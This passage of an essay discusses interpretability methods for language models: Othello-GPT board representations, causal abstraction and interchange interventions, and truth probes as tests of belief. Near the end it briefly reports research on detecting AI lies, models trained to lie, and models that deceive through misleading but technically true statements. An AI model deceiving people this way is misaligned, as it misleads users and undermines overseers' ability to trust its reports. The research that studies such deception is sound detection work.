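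This reply explains why we should expect local rules, but the objection doesn't deny that the model represents the board. The researchers themselves expect further work to add evidence that Othello-GPT computes the board as a step in predicting moves. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025), which uses decision trees to look for units that follow such rules, also describes the model as first updating the board and then using it to predict moves. The local rules are therefore compatible with states that represent individual squares, but they weaken the argument from unreachable boards. If the later layers check each line separately, an unreachable board need not be hard for the model, because every line on it may also occur on reachable boards. Success on unreachable boards shows that the model can combine the states of squares flexibly, but not that it has any state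 for the board as a whole.

The faulty rule about A4 raises the same problem as the frog and the pellet. Suppose the rule fires when C4 is "mine", and an early layer marks C4 as the opponent's. On a producer-based theory like Neander's, that mark may mean only that someone played A4 while B4 and C4 were occupied, which is true. On a consumer-based theory, it means that C4 is the opponent's, which is false, though a later layer corrects the mark. The model would then be making an error that no experimenter caused, and correcting the mark in the early layer would test whether the error ever leads to an illegal move.

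Late in the game, the model seems to rely less on the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about move 30, the right moves could increasingly be read from an earlier layer than the complete board could. As the board fills up, it becomes more likely that every empty square is a legal move, and they suggest that a simpler method that doesn't need the whole board may then be enough. Yet planted changes still worked in late positions, cutting the average number of errors from 1.99 to 0.11. The model apparently still uses the board even where it could perhaps do without it, either as a second way to find legal moves or to refine a first guess.

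Predicting legal moves is therefore a lenient test of a board model, because different boards can allow the same next moves. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, Vafa and colleagues (2024) devised stricter measures based on the Myhill–Nerode theorem. The theorem implies that two sequences of moves lead to the same state of a game exactly when they allow the same continuations, however long. A model with a coherent picture of the board should therefore allow the same continuations after any two games that reach the same position with the same player to move. If the positions differ, it should allow some continuation after one that it forbids after the other. In tests on navigation, logic puzzles and games such as Othello, Vafa and colleagues found that models that did well on existing tests varied in how coherent their underlying picture was.

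## Interchange interventions as a test of a whole algorithm

Planting a false disc in Othello-GPT tests whether the model uses the state of one square. It doesn't show what steps the model takes to work out the state of the squares from the moves, or the legal moves from the state of the squares. To study those steps, researchers write down a whole algorithm, match each of its variables to some part of the network, and check whether editing those parts changes the output as the algorithm predicts. The theory behind this method is causal abstraction.

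In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard use this theory to define what it takes for a physical system to carry out a computation. They treat an algorithm as a set of variables with a rule for computing each one from others. A neural network fits the same description, only with far more variables. In either case we can intervene by overriding a rule and holding a variable at a value of our choice. The algorithm H is an abstraction of the network L if

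τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

for every intervention i on the network that has a counterpart ω(i) in the algorithm. "Run" gives the values of all the variables after the intervention, and τ translates the network's numbers into values of the algorithm's variables. So we can edit the network, run it and translate the result, or we can make the matching edit to the algorithm and run that. The two routes must lead to the same place.

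The usual edit is an interchange intervention. We run the network on one input, the source, and save the values of some part of the network. We then run it on another input, the base, but replace that part's values with the saved ones. We make the same swap in the algorithm to find the output we should expect from the network. Unlike the probe-based edits to grammatical number, the swap needs no probe to decide how much to change an activation, because the new value comes from the network's run on the source.

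### Comparing two pairs of bits

The example in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* is a circuit that receives four bits. One variable, B₁, records whether the first two bits are the same, and another, B₂, records whether the last two are. The circuit outputs "yes" if B₁ and B₂ agree, which happens when both pairs match or neither does.

The network that implements it is a simplified version of one in *Causal Abstraction* (2023), an earlier paper by Geiger and others. Its first layer has four units:

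h₁ = max(0, x₁ − x₂), h₂ = max(0, x₂ − x₁)

h₃ = max(0, x₃ − x₄), h₄ = max(0, x₄ − x₃)

If the first two bits are the same, h₁ and h₂ are both 0. If they differ, one of the units is 1 and the other is 0. Let p be h₁ + h₂ and q be h₃ + h₄. The remaining layers compute

y = max(0, |p − q| − 0.99(p + q))

and the network answers "yes" when y is 0. If only one pair differs, y is 1 − 0.99, or 0.01, and the answer is "no". If both differ, the expression inside the brackets is −1.98, so y is 0.

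We match B₁ to the units h₁ and h₂, translating equal values as "same" and unequal values as "different". We match B₂ to h₃ and h₄ in the same way. We then take 1, 0, 1, 0 as the base and 1, 1, 0, 0 as the source, and replace the base's values for h₁ and h₂ with the source's.

| Run | h₁, h₂ | h₃, h₄ | y | Network | Circuit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 1, 0 | 1, 0 | 0 | yes | different, different: yes |
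| Source | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | yes | same, same: yes |
| Base with h₁ and h₂ from the source | 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0.01 | no | same, different: no |

The network answers "yes" to both inputs but "no" after the swap, as the circuit predicts. The swap can't have copied this answer from the source, because the source's answer was "yes". The later layers must have combined the new value with the information they already had about the second pair. This is an advantage over the edits that raised the score of "are" by moving an activation along the output weights.

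Researchers usually check only the output and report the interchange intervention accuracy, which is the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree. This score has to be compared with the score the network would get if the swapped part did nothing. With random bits, the source and base have the same value of B₁ half the time, and in those cases the algorithm predicts no change. A network that solves the task but ignores the swapped units would therefore score 50 per cent.

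### Learning where a variable sits

A trained network may not keep each variable in its own units. When Geiger and colleagues trained a network on a version of this task, they found no set of units that matched B₁ or B₂, but they found a match after rotating the activations. Rotation describes the same points with tilted axes, so a variable can lie along a direction that involves many units.

To find the rotation, they used distributed alignment search. The experimenter chooses a layer and decides how many of the new axes the variable should occupy. If it occupies one, with a direction u of length one, the swap is

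h′ = h_base + (u·h_source − u·h_base)u

This swap gives the base activation the source's value along u and leaves everything at right angles to u unchanged. The search for u starts with an arbitrary direction, performs many swaps, and compares the network's outputs with the algorithm's. It then adjusts u, but not the network, to bring the outputs closer. The experimenter tests the final direction on pairs of inputs not used in the search.

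A probe is trained to find a direction that separates the labels, whether or not later layers use it. Distributed alignment search tests for use as part of the search, because it searches for a direction along which swapping activations between inputs has the predicted effect. But any direction that produces the effect meets the search criterion, regardless of why it produces it.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, applied the method to Pythia models with between 31 million and 410 million parameters. In one prompt, Juana and Kristi find a mango, and the text ends with "Kristi gave it to". The right continuation is "Juana". The hypothesised algorithm has a single inner variable, which records whether the giver was named first or second. The algorithm then outputs the other name. If we swap in the variable's value from a sentence where the first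 person is the giver, the model should continue with "Kristi".

In the largest model, a linear map like the one above gave a nearly perfect score by the end of training. Earlier in training, its score roughly followed the model's accuracy on the task, which began to rise around step 3,000. That is what we would expect if the model had gradually acquired the variable.

The result is weaker evidence about what the variable represents. Like "plural subject" and "plural verb next", the descriptions "the giver was named first" and "the second name comes next" agree on every prompt in the task. To tell these descriptions apart, we would need an algorithm with more steps, or a second task that uses the giver's position for something else.

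### Misrepresentation as an imperfect match

Geiger, Harding and Icard argue that a causal abstraction can satisfy all three of Harding's criteria. In the circuit, B₂ carries information about whether the last two objects are the same, and the output depends on it. The matching units in the network therefore have both features too. Misrepresentation needs more care, because a network that matches the algorithm perfectly never makes a mistake on its own, so they consider a network that matches it almost perfectly.

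Damaging the network above can produce the kind of case that Harding's correcting intervention was meant to find. Suppose the connection from x₄ to h₄ is lost, so that h₄ is always 0. The pair 0, 1 now gives 0 for both h₃ and h₄, just as two identical bits would. The other three pairs give the same values as before. On the input 1, 0, 0, 1, y is 0.01 and the network answers "no", although both pairs differ and the answer should be "yes". If we swap in h₃ and h₄ from an input that ends in 1, 0, then y falls to 0 and the answer is right. The units were in the state that normally goes with "same" even though the bits were different, and putting the units into the state for "different" corrects the error.

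However, the damaged network perfectly matches another algorithm, which replaces B₂ with a variable that has the value "different" only when the third bit is 1 and the fourth is 0. On this description, the units never misrepresent anything. They correctly register that the third bit isn't larger than the fourth. This is the disjunction problem again. Geiger, Harding and Icard accept that misrepresentation here seems to depend on preferring some abstractions to others that may be more accurate.

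They suggest two reasons for such a preference. A simpler algorithm may better predict what the system will do in general, and a larger system might treat the wrong answers as errors and tend to correct them. The first reason gives little help with the damaged network, because the rival variable is about as simple as the original. The second helps more, because the rival algorithm gives the wrong answer on 4 of the 16 inputs, so further training on the task would tend to push the network away from it and towards the original. But the second reason depends on learning and success, as Shea's theory does, rather than on the match between network and algorithm.

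### Swaps that open a dormant pathway

In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), Makelov and colleagues, who include Geiger, describe a way for a swap to succeed along a direction the model doesn't normally use. The idea is easiest to see in an activation with three values. Suppose the model's output score is

score = 2 × (second value) + (third value)

and that inputs of one kind give (1, 0, 1), while inputs of the other kind give (−1, 0, −1). The third value does all the work. The first carries the same information, but later layers ignore it. The second would affect the score if it ever changed, but it is 0 on every input, so this pathway is dormant.

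The direction (0, 0, 1) is the right answer to where the variable sits. If the base is (−1, 0, −1) and the source is (1, 0, 1), the swap gives (−1, 0, 1), and the score rises from −1 to 1. Now try the direction that mixes the first two values equally, (1, 1, 0)/√2. The source and base differ along it because they differ in the first value. The swap moves the activation along the whole direction, however, so it changes the second value too:

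| Activation | Values | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Base | (−1, 0, −1) | −1 |
| Source | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap along (0, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Swap along (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (0, 1, −1) | 1 |

Both directions get a perfect interchange score in this swap and in its reverse. But the mixed direction works only by combining a value that later layers ignore with one that never varies. Distributed alignment search could return either direction. Makelov and colleagues report that the illusion also affects subspaces with more than one dimension, and demonstrate it in the same kind of task as the Juana and Kristi example.

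Wu and colleagues, again including Geiger, published a reply in 2024. As Sutter and colleagues summarise it, the reply argues that these illusions may come from particular ways of evaluating the swaps rather than from a basic flaw in the method, and that what counts as an illusion depends on the definition of causality. The last point has some merit, because if a cause is whatever we can change to control the output, the mixed direction counts as a cause. That is enough for someone who only wants to steer the model.

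But a claim about representation is usually meant to explain what the model does when nobody is editing it. In the example, the second value is always 0 in ordinary runs, so it can't explain the model's behavior in them. We can reveal this problem by swapping the two values separately. Swapping only the first changes nothing because later layers ignore it, and swapping only the second changes nothing because it is 0 in both activations. This check requires us to know which values to separate, which is easy with three values and much harder with several thousand.

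### Activations that no input produces

After the misleading swap, the activation was (0, 1, −1), which no input produces. Requiring every edited activation to be one the network could reach by itself would exclude this swap, but it would not exclude the swaps in the hand-built bit network. There, combining h₁ and h₂ from one input with h₃ and h₄ from another always gives the values that some third input would produce.

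The standard is too strict for most networks, though. In the three-value example, the honest swap gives (−1, 0, 1), which no input produces either, because the first and third values always agree. The mismatch is harmless because it doesn't affect later layers. An unnatural activation is a problem only when later layers respond to the unnatural part.

Suppose we set h₁ and h₂ in the bit network to 1 by hand, which no input does, while the last two bits of the input are the same. The two units are equal, so our translation gives "same", and the circuit would answer "yes". But the network gets p = 2 and q = 0, so y is 0.02 and it answers "no", because the later layers treat the state as "different". *Causal Abstraction* leaves the translation undefined for any state of the matched units that no input produces. This makes sense, because a state that never occurs has no established meaning against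 which to check the theory. It also means that a perfect match describes the network only within the range of inputs the experimenter considered.

Interchange interventions were supposed to keep experiments inside that range, since every value they insert came from a real run. But when an intervention replaces only the value along a learned direction, the later layers receive the new value combined with the rest of the activation, and that combination may fall outside the range.

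### Almost any network, almost any algorithm

All the maps so far have been rotations or simple groupings of units, but the definition of causal abstraction doesn't require this. *Causal Abstraction* leaves the choice open, on the grounds that a theory shouldn't assume that networks store everything linearly. Sutter and colleagues asked what happens if we allow any reversible map.

They prove that any algorithm for a task is then an abstraction of any network that solves the task, under a few further assumptions. The set of possible inputs must be countable, as it is for texts. Different inputs must give different activations at every layer. For each possible output, every layer must have some activation that leads to it. The network must also be large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order.

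The proof turns the map into something like a lookup table. The proof assumes that each activation belongs to only one input, so a sufficiently complicated map can identify the input, compute the value of the algorithm's variable, and store that value on one axis and everything else on the others. After a swap, the map has to turn the edited values back into an activation, and it can be built to return one that produces whatever output the algorithm requires. The same assumption made the information criterion trivial for probes with unlimited power.

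A proof that such maps exist doesn't show that researchers would find them in practice, so Sutter and colleagues also trained some. They used a network with three layers of 16 units that solved a continuous version of the equality task with more than 99 per cent accuracy. With rotations, the match to the two-variable algorithm was much worse in the third layer than in the first two, but with a flexible non-linear map it was nearly perfect in all three. An experimenter would therefore conclude from the rotations that the third layer no longer represents the two comparisons separately, but from the flexible map that it does.

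The results for untrained networks are more worrying. The most complex map reached over 80 per cent on an equality network with random weights. On the task about who receives the mango, non-linear maps matched randomly initialised Pythia models of every size perfectly. In the 410-million-parameter model, an eight-layer map was close to perfect throughout the model's training, including the long period before the model could do the task. The theorem doesn't apply to these networks, because they don't solve the task. Presumably the map learned to do the task itself, and used the network only to carry the input and deliver the answer.

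Rotations can also have this problem. Sutter and colleagues found that linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model's own accuracy, which suggests that the maps can learn some of the task themselves. The misleading direction in the three-value example is also linear, so banning non-linear maps wouldn't have excluded it.

The flexible maps failed in one case. A third algorithm for the equality task copies the first object into its inner variable and does everything else in one step. The theorem covers this algorithm, but the score stayed around 50 per cent with every kind of map. Sutter and colleagues think their non-linear map wasn't powerful enough, because the network's activations do seem to identify the first object. So a high score isn't guaranteed in practice, and how easily a map can be learned may be informative beyond the fact that the map exists.

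### The appeal to generalisation

Geiger, Harding and Icard accept the theorem. They recognise it as a stronger form of an objection that Hilary Putnam raised in 1988 and John Searle in 1992. The objection was that if carrying out a computation only requires some mapping from physical states to computational ones, then a rock carries out nearly every computation. David Chalmers had replied that the parts of the object must also cause changes in one another as the computation requires. The theorem leads to much the same conclusion for neural networks even when Chalmers's requirement is met.

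They respond by separating implementation from explanation. On their view, a network may implement an algorithm under a very strange map, since we can use the map to control the network, but few such facts explain anything. We usually want to know what a system will do on inputs we haven't tried, or after more training, rather than just account for a fixed list of inputs and outputs. A strange map gives us no reason to expect anything in particular in those new cases.

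They illustrate this with a child who can judge whether two shapes stand in the same relation as two faces. If the child does this by checking each pair for sameness and comparing the results, and can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow, the child should manage shapes and arrows as well. If the child fails, we should conclude that the inner state represented sameness only within a limited domain.

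One of Sutter and colleagues' own experiments supports this defence. When they trained a map on sentences with one set of names and tested it on sentences with different names, it scored low. The map had apparently learned facts about particular names instead of a variable the model uses for names in general. Geiger, Harding and Icard cite a 2025 study by Huang and colleagues that used only linear maps. It found that the variables they located helped predict a model's behaviour on changed versions of a task. For example, a question about whether a price lies between two numbers might give the price in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars.

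Generalisation is a good test, but failing it isn't conclusive. A child who can't tell the arrows apart will fail with arrows even if they understand sameness. A model might use one variable for all names, while a map trained on only a few fails on others because it picked up irrelevant details of those few. Passing isn't conclusive either, unless the new inputs differ from the old ones in a way that matters. Sutter and colleagues' flexible maps generalised to new sentences with familiar names, even in models with random weights. Researchers have to decide which differences matter, and that decision partly settles whether the content is "same", "same shape" or something narrower.

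A map that generalises may still not be unique. In *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, Sun and Toneva (2026) treat alignment with an algorithm as necessary but not sufficient to show that the model implements it. They cite work by Méloux and colleagues showing that one network can match several algorithms and one algorithm can match several parts of a network. Sun and Toneva's method compares two models without specifying an algorithm. It alters parts of each model that don't affect its behaviour on the task, then checks whether the model's activations resemble those of its own altered versions more than those of the other model. The score is 1 if this check can't tell the two models apart and 0 if it always can.

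The tests covered two model families, GPT-2 and Pythia. On the task of naming who receives something, the average was 0.73 within one family and 0.92 within the other, but only 0.13 between them. This fits earlier findings that the two families solve the task with different components. An algorithm with one inner variable could match both families and would miss this difference, whatever it is. However, the method also restricts maps, because it counts two sets of activations as similar when a linear transformation can turn one into the other.

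### What the choice of map decides

This kind of experiment assumes that a state gets its content from its role in an algorithm. In the circuit, B₂ means "the last two objects are the same" because of its position between the inputs and the answer, provided that the inputs and the answer already have meanings. This is close to the functional-role theories of Harman and Block, although Geiger, Harding and Icard don't claim that role is all there is to content. If roles come from algorithms, and the permitted maps determine which algorithms a network has, then restricting the maps also restricts what the network can represent.

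A second circuit in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* shows how much can depend on which maps are allowed. Its first variable, d₁, records whether the two bits in the first pair are the same. Its second, d₂, computes the final answer directly from all four bits, and the output copies d₂. No variable records whether the bits in the second pair are the same. But if we write +1 for "same" or "yes" and −1 for "different" or "no", the value for the second pair is always d₁ × d₂. If the map is allowed to multiply variables, we can therefore find the original algorithm in this circuit, including a variable for the second pair.

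To set the first pair to "different" under this map, an experimenter has to override d₁ and replace the rule for d₂ with one that gives "yes" exactly when the second pair differs. Geiger, Harding and Icard conclude that the vehicle for B₁ in such a circuit has to be something like an operation on the circuit, not a set of activation values. This broadens the idea of a vehicle well beyond the firing of some cells behind a frog's eye.

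Othello-GPT involves the same kind of product. Linear maps recover "mine" and "yours", and maps that can multiply also recover black and white. So the restriction to linear maps partly determined which content was attributed to the model, which is what a theory of content is supposed to determine.

Allowing only linear maps needs a justification. We can't choose maps by whether they respect what the states represent, because this approach uses a map to find out what the states represent. Some philosophers avoid this circularity by giving an independent account of content first, but then content no longer comes from the algorithm. A better argument for linear maps is that later layers can easily read what is stored linearly, so these maps are more likely to pick out states the network uses. That is a claim about how networks work, and it could be false for some of them.

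One exception comes from Csordás and colleagues, who found in 2024 that small recurrent networks trained to repeat sequences of symbols use clearly non-linear codes. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no pretrained large language model in which a non-linear code carries a variable of this kind. But they point out that work on language models has generally assumed linear maps from the start, and a search with linear tools would probably miss such a code.

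## Probes for truth as a test of belief

A sentence's truth usually depends on the world as well as its words, unlike a grammatical feature such as having a plural subject. "Tripoli is a city in Libya" and "Tripoli is a city in Norway" have the same grammar, so a model whose activations mark one as true and the other as false must be drawing on something it learned in training. If the model also uses this difference when it produces its output, it has something like a belief. Herrmann and Levinstein look for this kind of state, an internal tag for "true" or "false" that the model combines with other information to compute its output.

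The computer scientist Murray Shanahan argued in 2022 that a bare language model can't be sensitive to truth, because it only models which words are likely to follow which. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that this confuses a system's goal with its means. An investor may care only about profit and still need beliefs about which firms will do well. Similarly, tracking truth could help a model predict words. Azaria and Mitchell (2023), in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*, point out that a text which has just stated that the sun orbits the Earth will probably go on to call this an old misconception. That tracking truth would be useful doesn't show that any model does it.

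### Training a probe with labels and without

Azaria and Mitchell collected 6,084 true and false statements on six topics, such as cities, animals and chemical elements. They trained a small neural network to predict from a language model's activations whether a statement was true, and tested it each time on a topic left out of its training. At the best layer, its accuracy averaged 71 per cent on OPT-6.7b and 83 per cent on Llama 2 7B, two models from Meta. OPT was right only about 54 per cent of the time when asked directly whether statements were true, with a few labelled examples in the prompt.

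The probe's scores didn't just track the probability the model assigned to each sentence. OPT gave "The Earth is flat" a probability thousands of times higher than "The world is round and rotates", since short and familiar sentences get higher probabilities. But the probe gave the first sentence a 0.03 chance of being true and the second 0.62.

Labels restrict this method to questions that people can already answer. Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, therefore look for truth without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), gives the model each yes-no question twice, once with the answer "yes" and once with "no". It then trains a probe to assign the two versions probabilities p⁺ and p⁻ that minimise

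(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term of the loss is zero when the probabilities add up to one, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second penalizes a probe that outputs 0.5 for everything. Two outputs of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25, while 0.9 and 0.1 give 0.01. Before training, Burns and colleagues subtract the average "yes" activation from each "yes" activation, and do the same for "no", so that the probe won't just detect which answer is present.

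Across ten datasets and five models, CCS averaged 71.2 per cent accuracy, compared with 67.2 per cent for the models' own answers after correcting for a bias towards one answer. Burns and colleagues also began prompts with example questions that were answered incorrectly. This had little effect on most models, but the accuracy of UnifiedQA's answers fell from 80.4 to 70.9 per cent, while CCS on the same model went from 82.1 to 83.8 per cent. We would expect this result if the model represented the truth internally while outputting something else.

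### What happens when a sentence contains "not"

Levinstein and Herrmann repeated both experiments on LLaMA 30B, which has 60 layers. Azaria and Mitchell's statements included few negations, so Levinstein and Herrmann wrote some, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". About half of the new sentences were true. The table gives the accuracy of the labelled probes in per cent.

| Test sentences | Negations in training | Layer 52 | Layer 56 | Layer 60 |
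|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific facts | none added | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.6 |
| Negated facts | none added | 37.3 | 37.3 | 40.8 |
| Negated facts | about companies | 60.1 | 56.8 | 52.6 |
| Companies | none added | 74.2 | 76.6 | 72.2 |
| Negated companies | none added | 43.1 | 46.0 | 55.5 |
| Negated companies | about facts | 59.6 | 62.9 | 56.7 |

Negating a sentence reverses its truth value, so a probe that scores 37 per cent on the negated facts agrees with the truth of the original sentences 63 per cent of the time. It may have been detecting something like whether "earth", "orbit" and "sun" belong together, which correlates with truth as long as no sentence contains "not". Training on some negated sentences helped only a little, even though these probes had also seen the positive version of every test sentence.

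CCS did no better, with accuracy between 50 and 57 per cent. It can't score below 50, because researchers decide afterwards which end of the probe's scale to call "true". Its loss was nevertheless tiny. At layer 56, the probe gave positive sentences an average of 0.99 and negated ones 0.01, although only about half the positive ones were true. It had learned to detect negation, despite the subtraction that was supposed to prevent this. *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) identifies the assumption behind the failure, which is that truth will be the most prominent difference left after the subtraction.

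Better data would remove some of these errors, but Levinstein and Herrmann doubt that it could isolate truth, which is the same problem as the fly and the pellet. Labelled sentences have to be undisputed, and for such sentences "true" coincides with "true and easy to check online" and with "accepted by scientists". Training without labels doesn't help, because the probabilities of "true and commonly believed" and its negation also add up to one.

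### Editing along a truth direction

Marks and Tegmark, in *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), also tested whether models use the information about truth that probes find. They looked for a truth direction with mass-mean probing, which is based on the difference between the average activations for true and false statements. As Herrmann and Levinstein describe the experiment, the model judges whether a statement such as "Paris is in France" is true or false. The experimenter compares the probabilities of "True" and "False" before and after moving the activation from the true side to the false side. If such edits systematically make the answers worse, the model was probably using the direction. Marks and Tegmark conclude that language models represent truth linearly once they are large enough.

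The direction could just mean "answer 'True'" and have nothing to do with where Paris is, the same ambiguity as between "plural subject" and "plural verb next". A better test would change what the model treats as true and check whether its behavior on another task changes.

### Four standards

Herrmann and Levinstein propose four standards for calling a state belief-like, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

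| Standard | Test | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Compare the probe's readings with the facts on settled questions | "Paris is the capital of France", but not "humans have free will" |
| Coherence | Compare readings for negations, combinations and rewordings | "The cup is to the right of the dog" and "the dog is to the left of the cup" get the same reading |
| Uniformity | Use one probe, unchanged, on a new subject | A probe trained on the locations of cities also works for the sizes of numbers |
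| Use | Edit the state and see whether behaviour that depends on it gets worse | The model stops recommending an umbrella for the rain |

Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy and use conditions correspond to Harding's information and use criteria. They regard her misrepresentation criterion as redundant here. Their other two conditions, coherence and uniformity, have no counterpart in her list.

In the umbrella example, the prompt describes someone who is going out in the rain, wants to stay dry, and can take an umbrella, a newspaper or an apple. The experimenter finds the model's state for "umbrellas help keep people dry" and pushes it towards "false". If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was using that state as we use beliefs. This avoids the problem with "True" and "False", since the edited state is about umbrellas rather than which word to write.

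The example works because the prompt supplies a goal. What a belief leads to depends on what the believer wants, so use is harder to test for beliefs than for grammar. If we change a subject from plural to singular, we expect a singular verb. But an honest model and a deceptive one would write different things, even though both would do better with true beliefs. To predict how an output will get worse, an experimenter therefore needs a hypothesis about the model's aims as well as its beliefs.

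Herrmann and Levinstein acknowledge that uniformity mainly benefits the researcher. A model could represent truth separately for geography and arithmetic, in which case a probe trained on one would not work on the other. Marks and Tegmark found some evidence of this kind of separation. The truth direction for statements about cities seems to differ from the one for their negations, and one of the three main explanations they offer is that models have no unified truth feature. We could still say that such a model tracks the truth, though it wouldn't have a single state that does so.

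### Why beliefs have to fit together

BERT encodes grammatical number differently for nouns and verbs, and there is nothing irrational about that, but beliefs can conflict with one another. Suppose a probe gives "Paris is in France" a probability of 0.9 and "Paris is not in France" 0.4. These probabilities are inconsistent wherever Paris is, because they add up to more than 1. Someone who priced bets by them would pay £1.30 for a pair of tickets of which exactly one pays out £1, and would be certain to lose 30p. A test of coherence therefore judges the model by a norm of rationality, since it uses the rules of probability as a standard for how confident someone *ought* to be in one thing, given their confidence in others.

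Some philosophers think such norms are part of what belief is. Donald Davidson and David Lewis held that we can't interpret anything as having beliefs unless those beliefs mostly cohere. This requirement goes beyond Neander's and Millikan's theories, which assign content to the frog's signal regardless of how well it fits with the frog's other states.

The standard of coherence can't be strict, because people contradict themselves and we usually call them inconsistent instead of concluding that they believe nothing. Herrmann and Levinstein accept this and ask only that a model's internal states be coherent enough for talk of belief to be useful. They set no threshold, so two researchers could agree on every probe result and still disagree about whether the model has beliefs.

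### A bad probe, a false belief or no belief

Suppose a probe gives "Tripoli is a city in Libya" a probability of 0.1. The probe may be reading the wrong thing, the model may believe that Tripoli is somewhere else, or the model may have no belief either way. Azaria and Mitchell's results show how hard it is to tell which explanation is right. On Llama 2, their probe was right about 92 per cent of the statements about cities but only 69 per cent of those about chemical elements. They suspect that the models' training data contained less about elements, in which case the probe would have been correctly detecting ignorance. But the probe was trained on other topics and may have transferred badly to this one. The label can also be wrong. Their judges marked "Lima gets an average of 1 hour of sunshine per day" as false, although Azaria and Mitchell say it is true in winter.

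A probe can also be highly accurate without measuring what the model believes. Levinstein and Herrmann imagine someone who forecasts share prices by asking an uncle who is always wrong, then predicting the opposite. The forecasts are accurate and depend entirely on the uncle's advice, but the uncle doesn't believe them or use them when he buys shares. Similarly, if a model were systematically wrong about some subject, a probe trained on gold labels would learn to reverse the model's errors, and we would credit the model with true beliefs it doesn't have.

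The probe's score alone cannot separate the three cases. If the model falsely believes that Tripoli is in Egypt, its answers should place the city there however the question is worded, and it should advise a visitor to bring Egyptian pounds. Correcting the state should improve all of these answers together. If the answers were right all along and edits along the probe's direction have no effect on them, the probe is probably bad. If the answers change with the wording of the question, and no edit we try makes them agree, it is more plausible that the model has no belief about where Tripoli is. By this reasoning, the failures on negation look like bad probes, since the alternative is that LLaMA 30B believed a great many statements along with their negations.

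Herrmann and Levinstein's accuracy standard assumes that the model is mostly right about easy questions. They compare this to interpreting a speaker of an unknown language, where we would start with whether it is raining rather than with monetary policy. They recognise that a model trained on false text might have reasonable but false beliefs, and so fail the standard. They still prefer accuracy because it is hard to say what a model ought to believe after reading much of the internet. This preference is sensible for models trained on ordinary text. They hope to look for systematic false beliefs once a probe works on true ones, but that plan assumes that a model encodes its mistakes in the same way as its knowledge. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) is more pessimistic, describing claims about a model's internal beliefs as difficult to establish at best and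 possibly underdetermined.

Most truth probes can only label a statement true or false, even when the model has no view on it. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025), in *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, argue that existing methods rest on three flawed assumptions, and propose a probe with more than two classes. Their probe uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that lets a classifier leave a case undecided when the evidence is weak.

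### Truth probes in newer models

Work from 2025 and 2026 gives further reasons for caution about how far truth probes generalise. Cheang and colleagues (2026), cited in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace* (2026), conclude that internal states mainly reflect the recall of knowledge rather than truthfulness. A probe that detected recall could do well on familiar topics but fail on a false statement that prompts the model to recall familiar facts.

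A probe's reliability can also depend on context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) reports failures during role play, as well as spurious correlations. Role play also complicates the idea of belief. If a model is writing as someone who thinks the Earth is flat, and a probe classifies "the Earth is flat" as true, the probe may be picking up what the character believes. Levinstein and Herrmann had already listed "believed by person X" among the properties that a probe could mistake for truth. Another 2026 paper, *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, reports the finding stated in its title. If the representation of truth is among those that change, a probe trained on isolated sentences may work early in a conversation but fail later.

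Newer models can also say more about what they take to be true, so a probe has to do better to improve on asking them. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, tested ways of detecting lies, including lies it had trained models to tell. When the model was asked to classify its own statements, its answers ranked a randomly chosen truthful statement above a randomly chosen lie 82 per cent of the time on average, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. Using a model with extra honesty training as the judge raised this to 88 per cent. The tasks are too different for a direct comparison with OPT in 2023, when asking was almost useless. Still, a probe that scored below 82 per cent on these tests would give us little reason to think it had found a belief the model wouldn't report.

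Detecting lies is also a different aim from finding beliefs. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, studied three open models and found that some reliably deceive by making statements that are misleading but not false. A truth probe that classifies such a statement as true is correct, even though it fails to detect the deception.

### What a belief would not show

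Wu (2026), in *Map Users and Mapmakers*, argues that a system may use a representation perfectly and still be unable to find things out for itself or change its mind. On this view, even if some state did meet all four standards, it wouldn't follow that the model has these abilities.

Wu imagines two systems with the same accurate map of six places and the same procedure for finding routes. They give identical answers to every question about the map, including questions nobody has asked before. Both then receive reports about a new network that state whether each of the fifteen possible connections exists. One system builds a new map from the reports, while the other keeps the old one. No question about the old map could have revealed this difference.

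Similarly, a system might correctly apply any rule stated in words, such as "it belongs if it has a trigger and a charge", but be unable to find the rule from labelled examples. Another might find rules from examples but choose useless examples when it has to pick its own, or lose what it learned when its memory is cleared. Wu treats these as separate abilities that each need their own evidence. For instance, the edits to Othello-GPT show that the model uses its representation of the board to predict moves, but not that it could learn another game from examples.

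Wu's systems are invented, and one has no way to learn, so the example doesn't show what real models lack. Wu acknowledges this and accepts that an ability to learn may be the best explanation of a model's wider record. The argument shows only that we can't infer that ability from the representation alone.

What a truth probe shows about belief depends on what we think belief requires. Someone who thinks a belief must be changeable by evidence would also have to test for revision. For example, they could give a model good evidence in the prompt that a city has moved to another country, and check whether the model's states about the city's currency and laws change too. Herrmann and Levinstein leave consistency over time out of their four standards, partly because methods for measuring it are still undeveloped, so a state could meet all four and never respond to new evidence.

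## Sparse autoencoder features and the test of a label

In the experiments on grammar, Othello and truth, researchers chose a property and then looked for it in a model. With a sparse autoencoder, they first train a separate network to break the model's activations into thousands of simpler parts, called features, and then ask what each feature represents. The answer is a label in words, and it isn't obvious how to tell whether the label is right.

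### From an activation to a labelled feature

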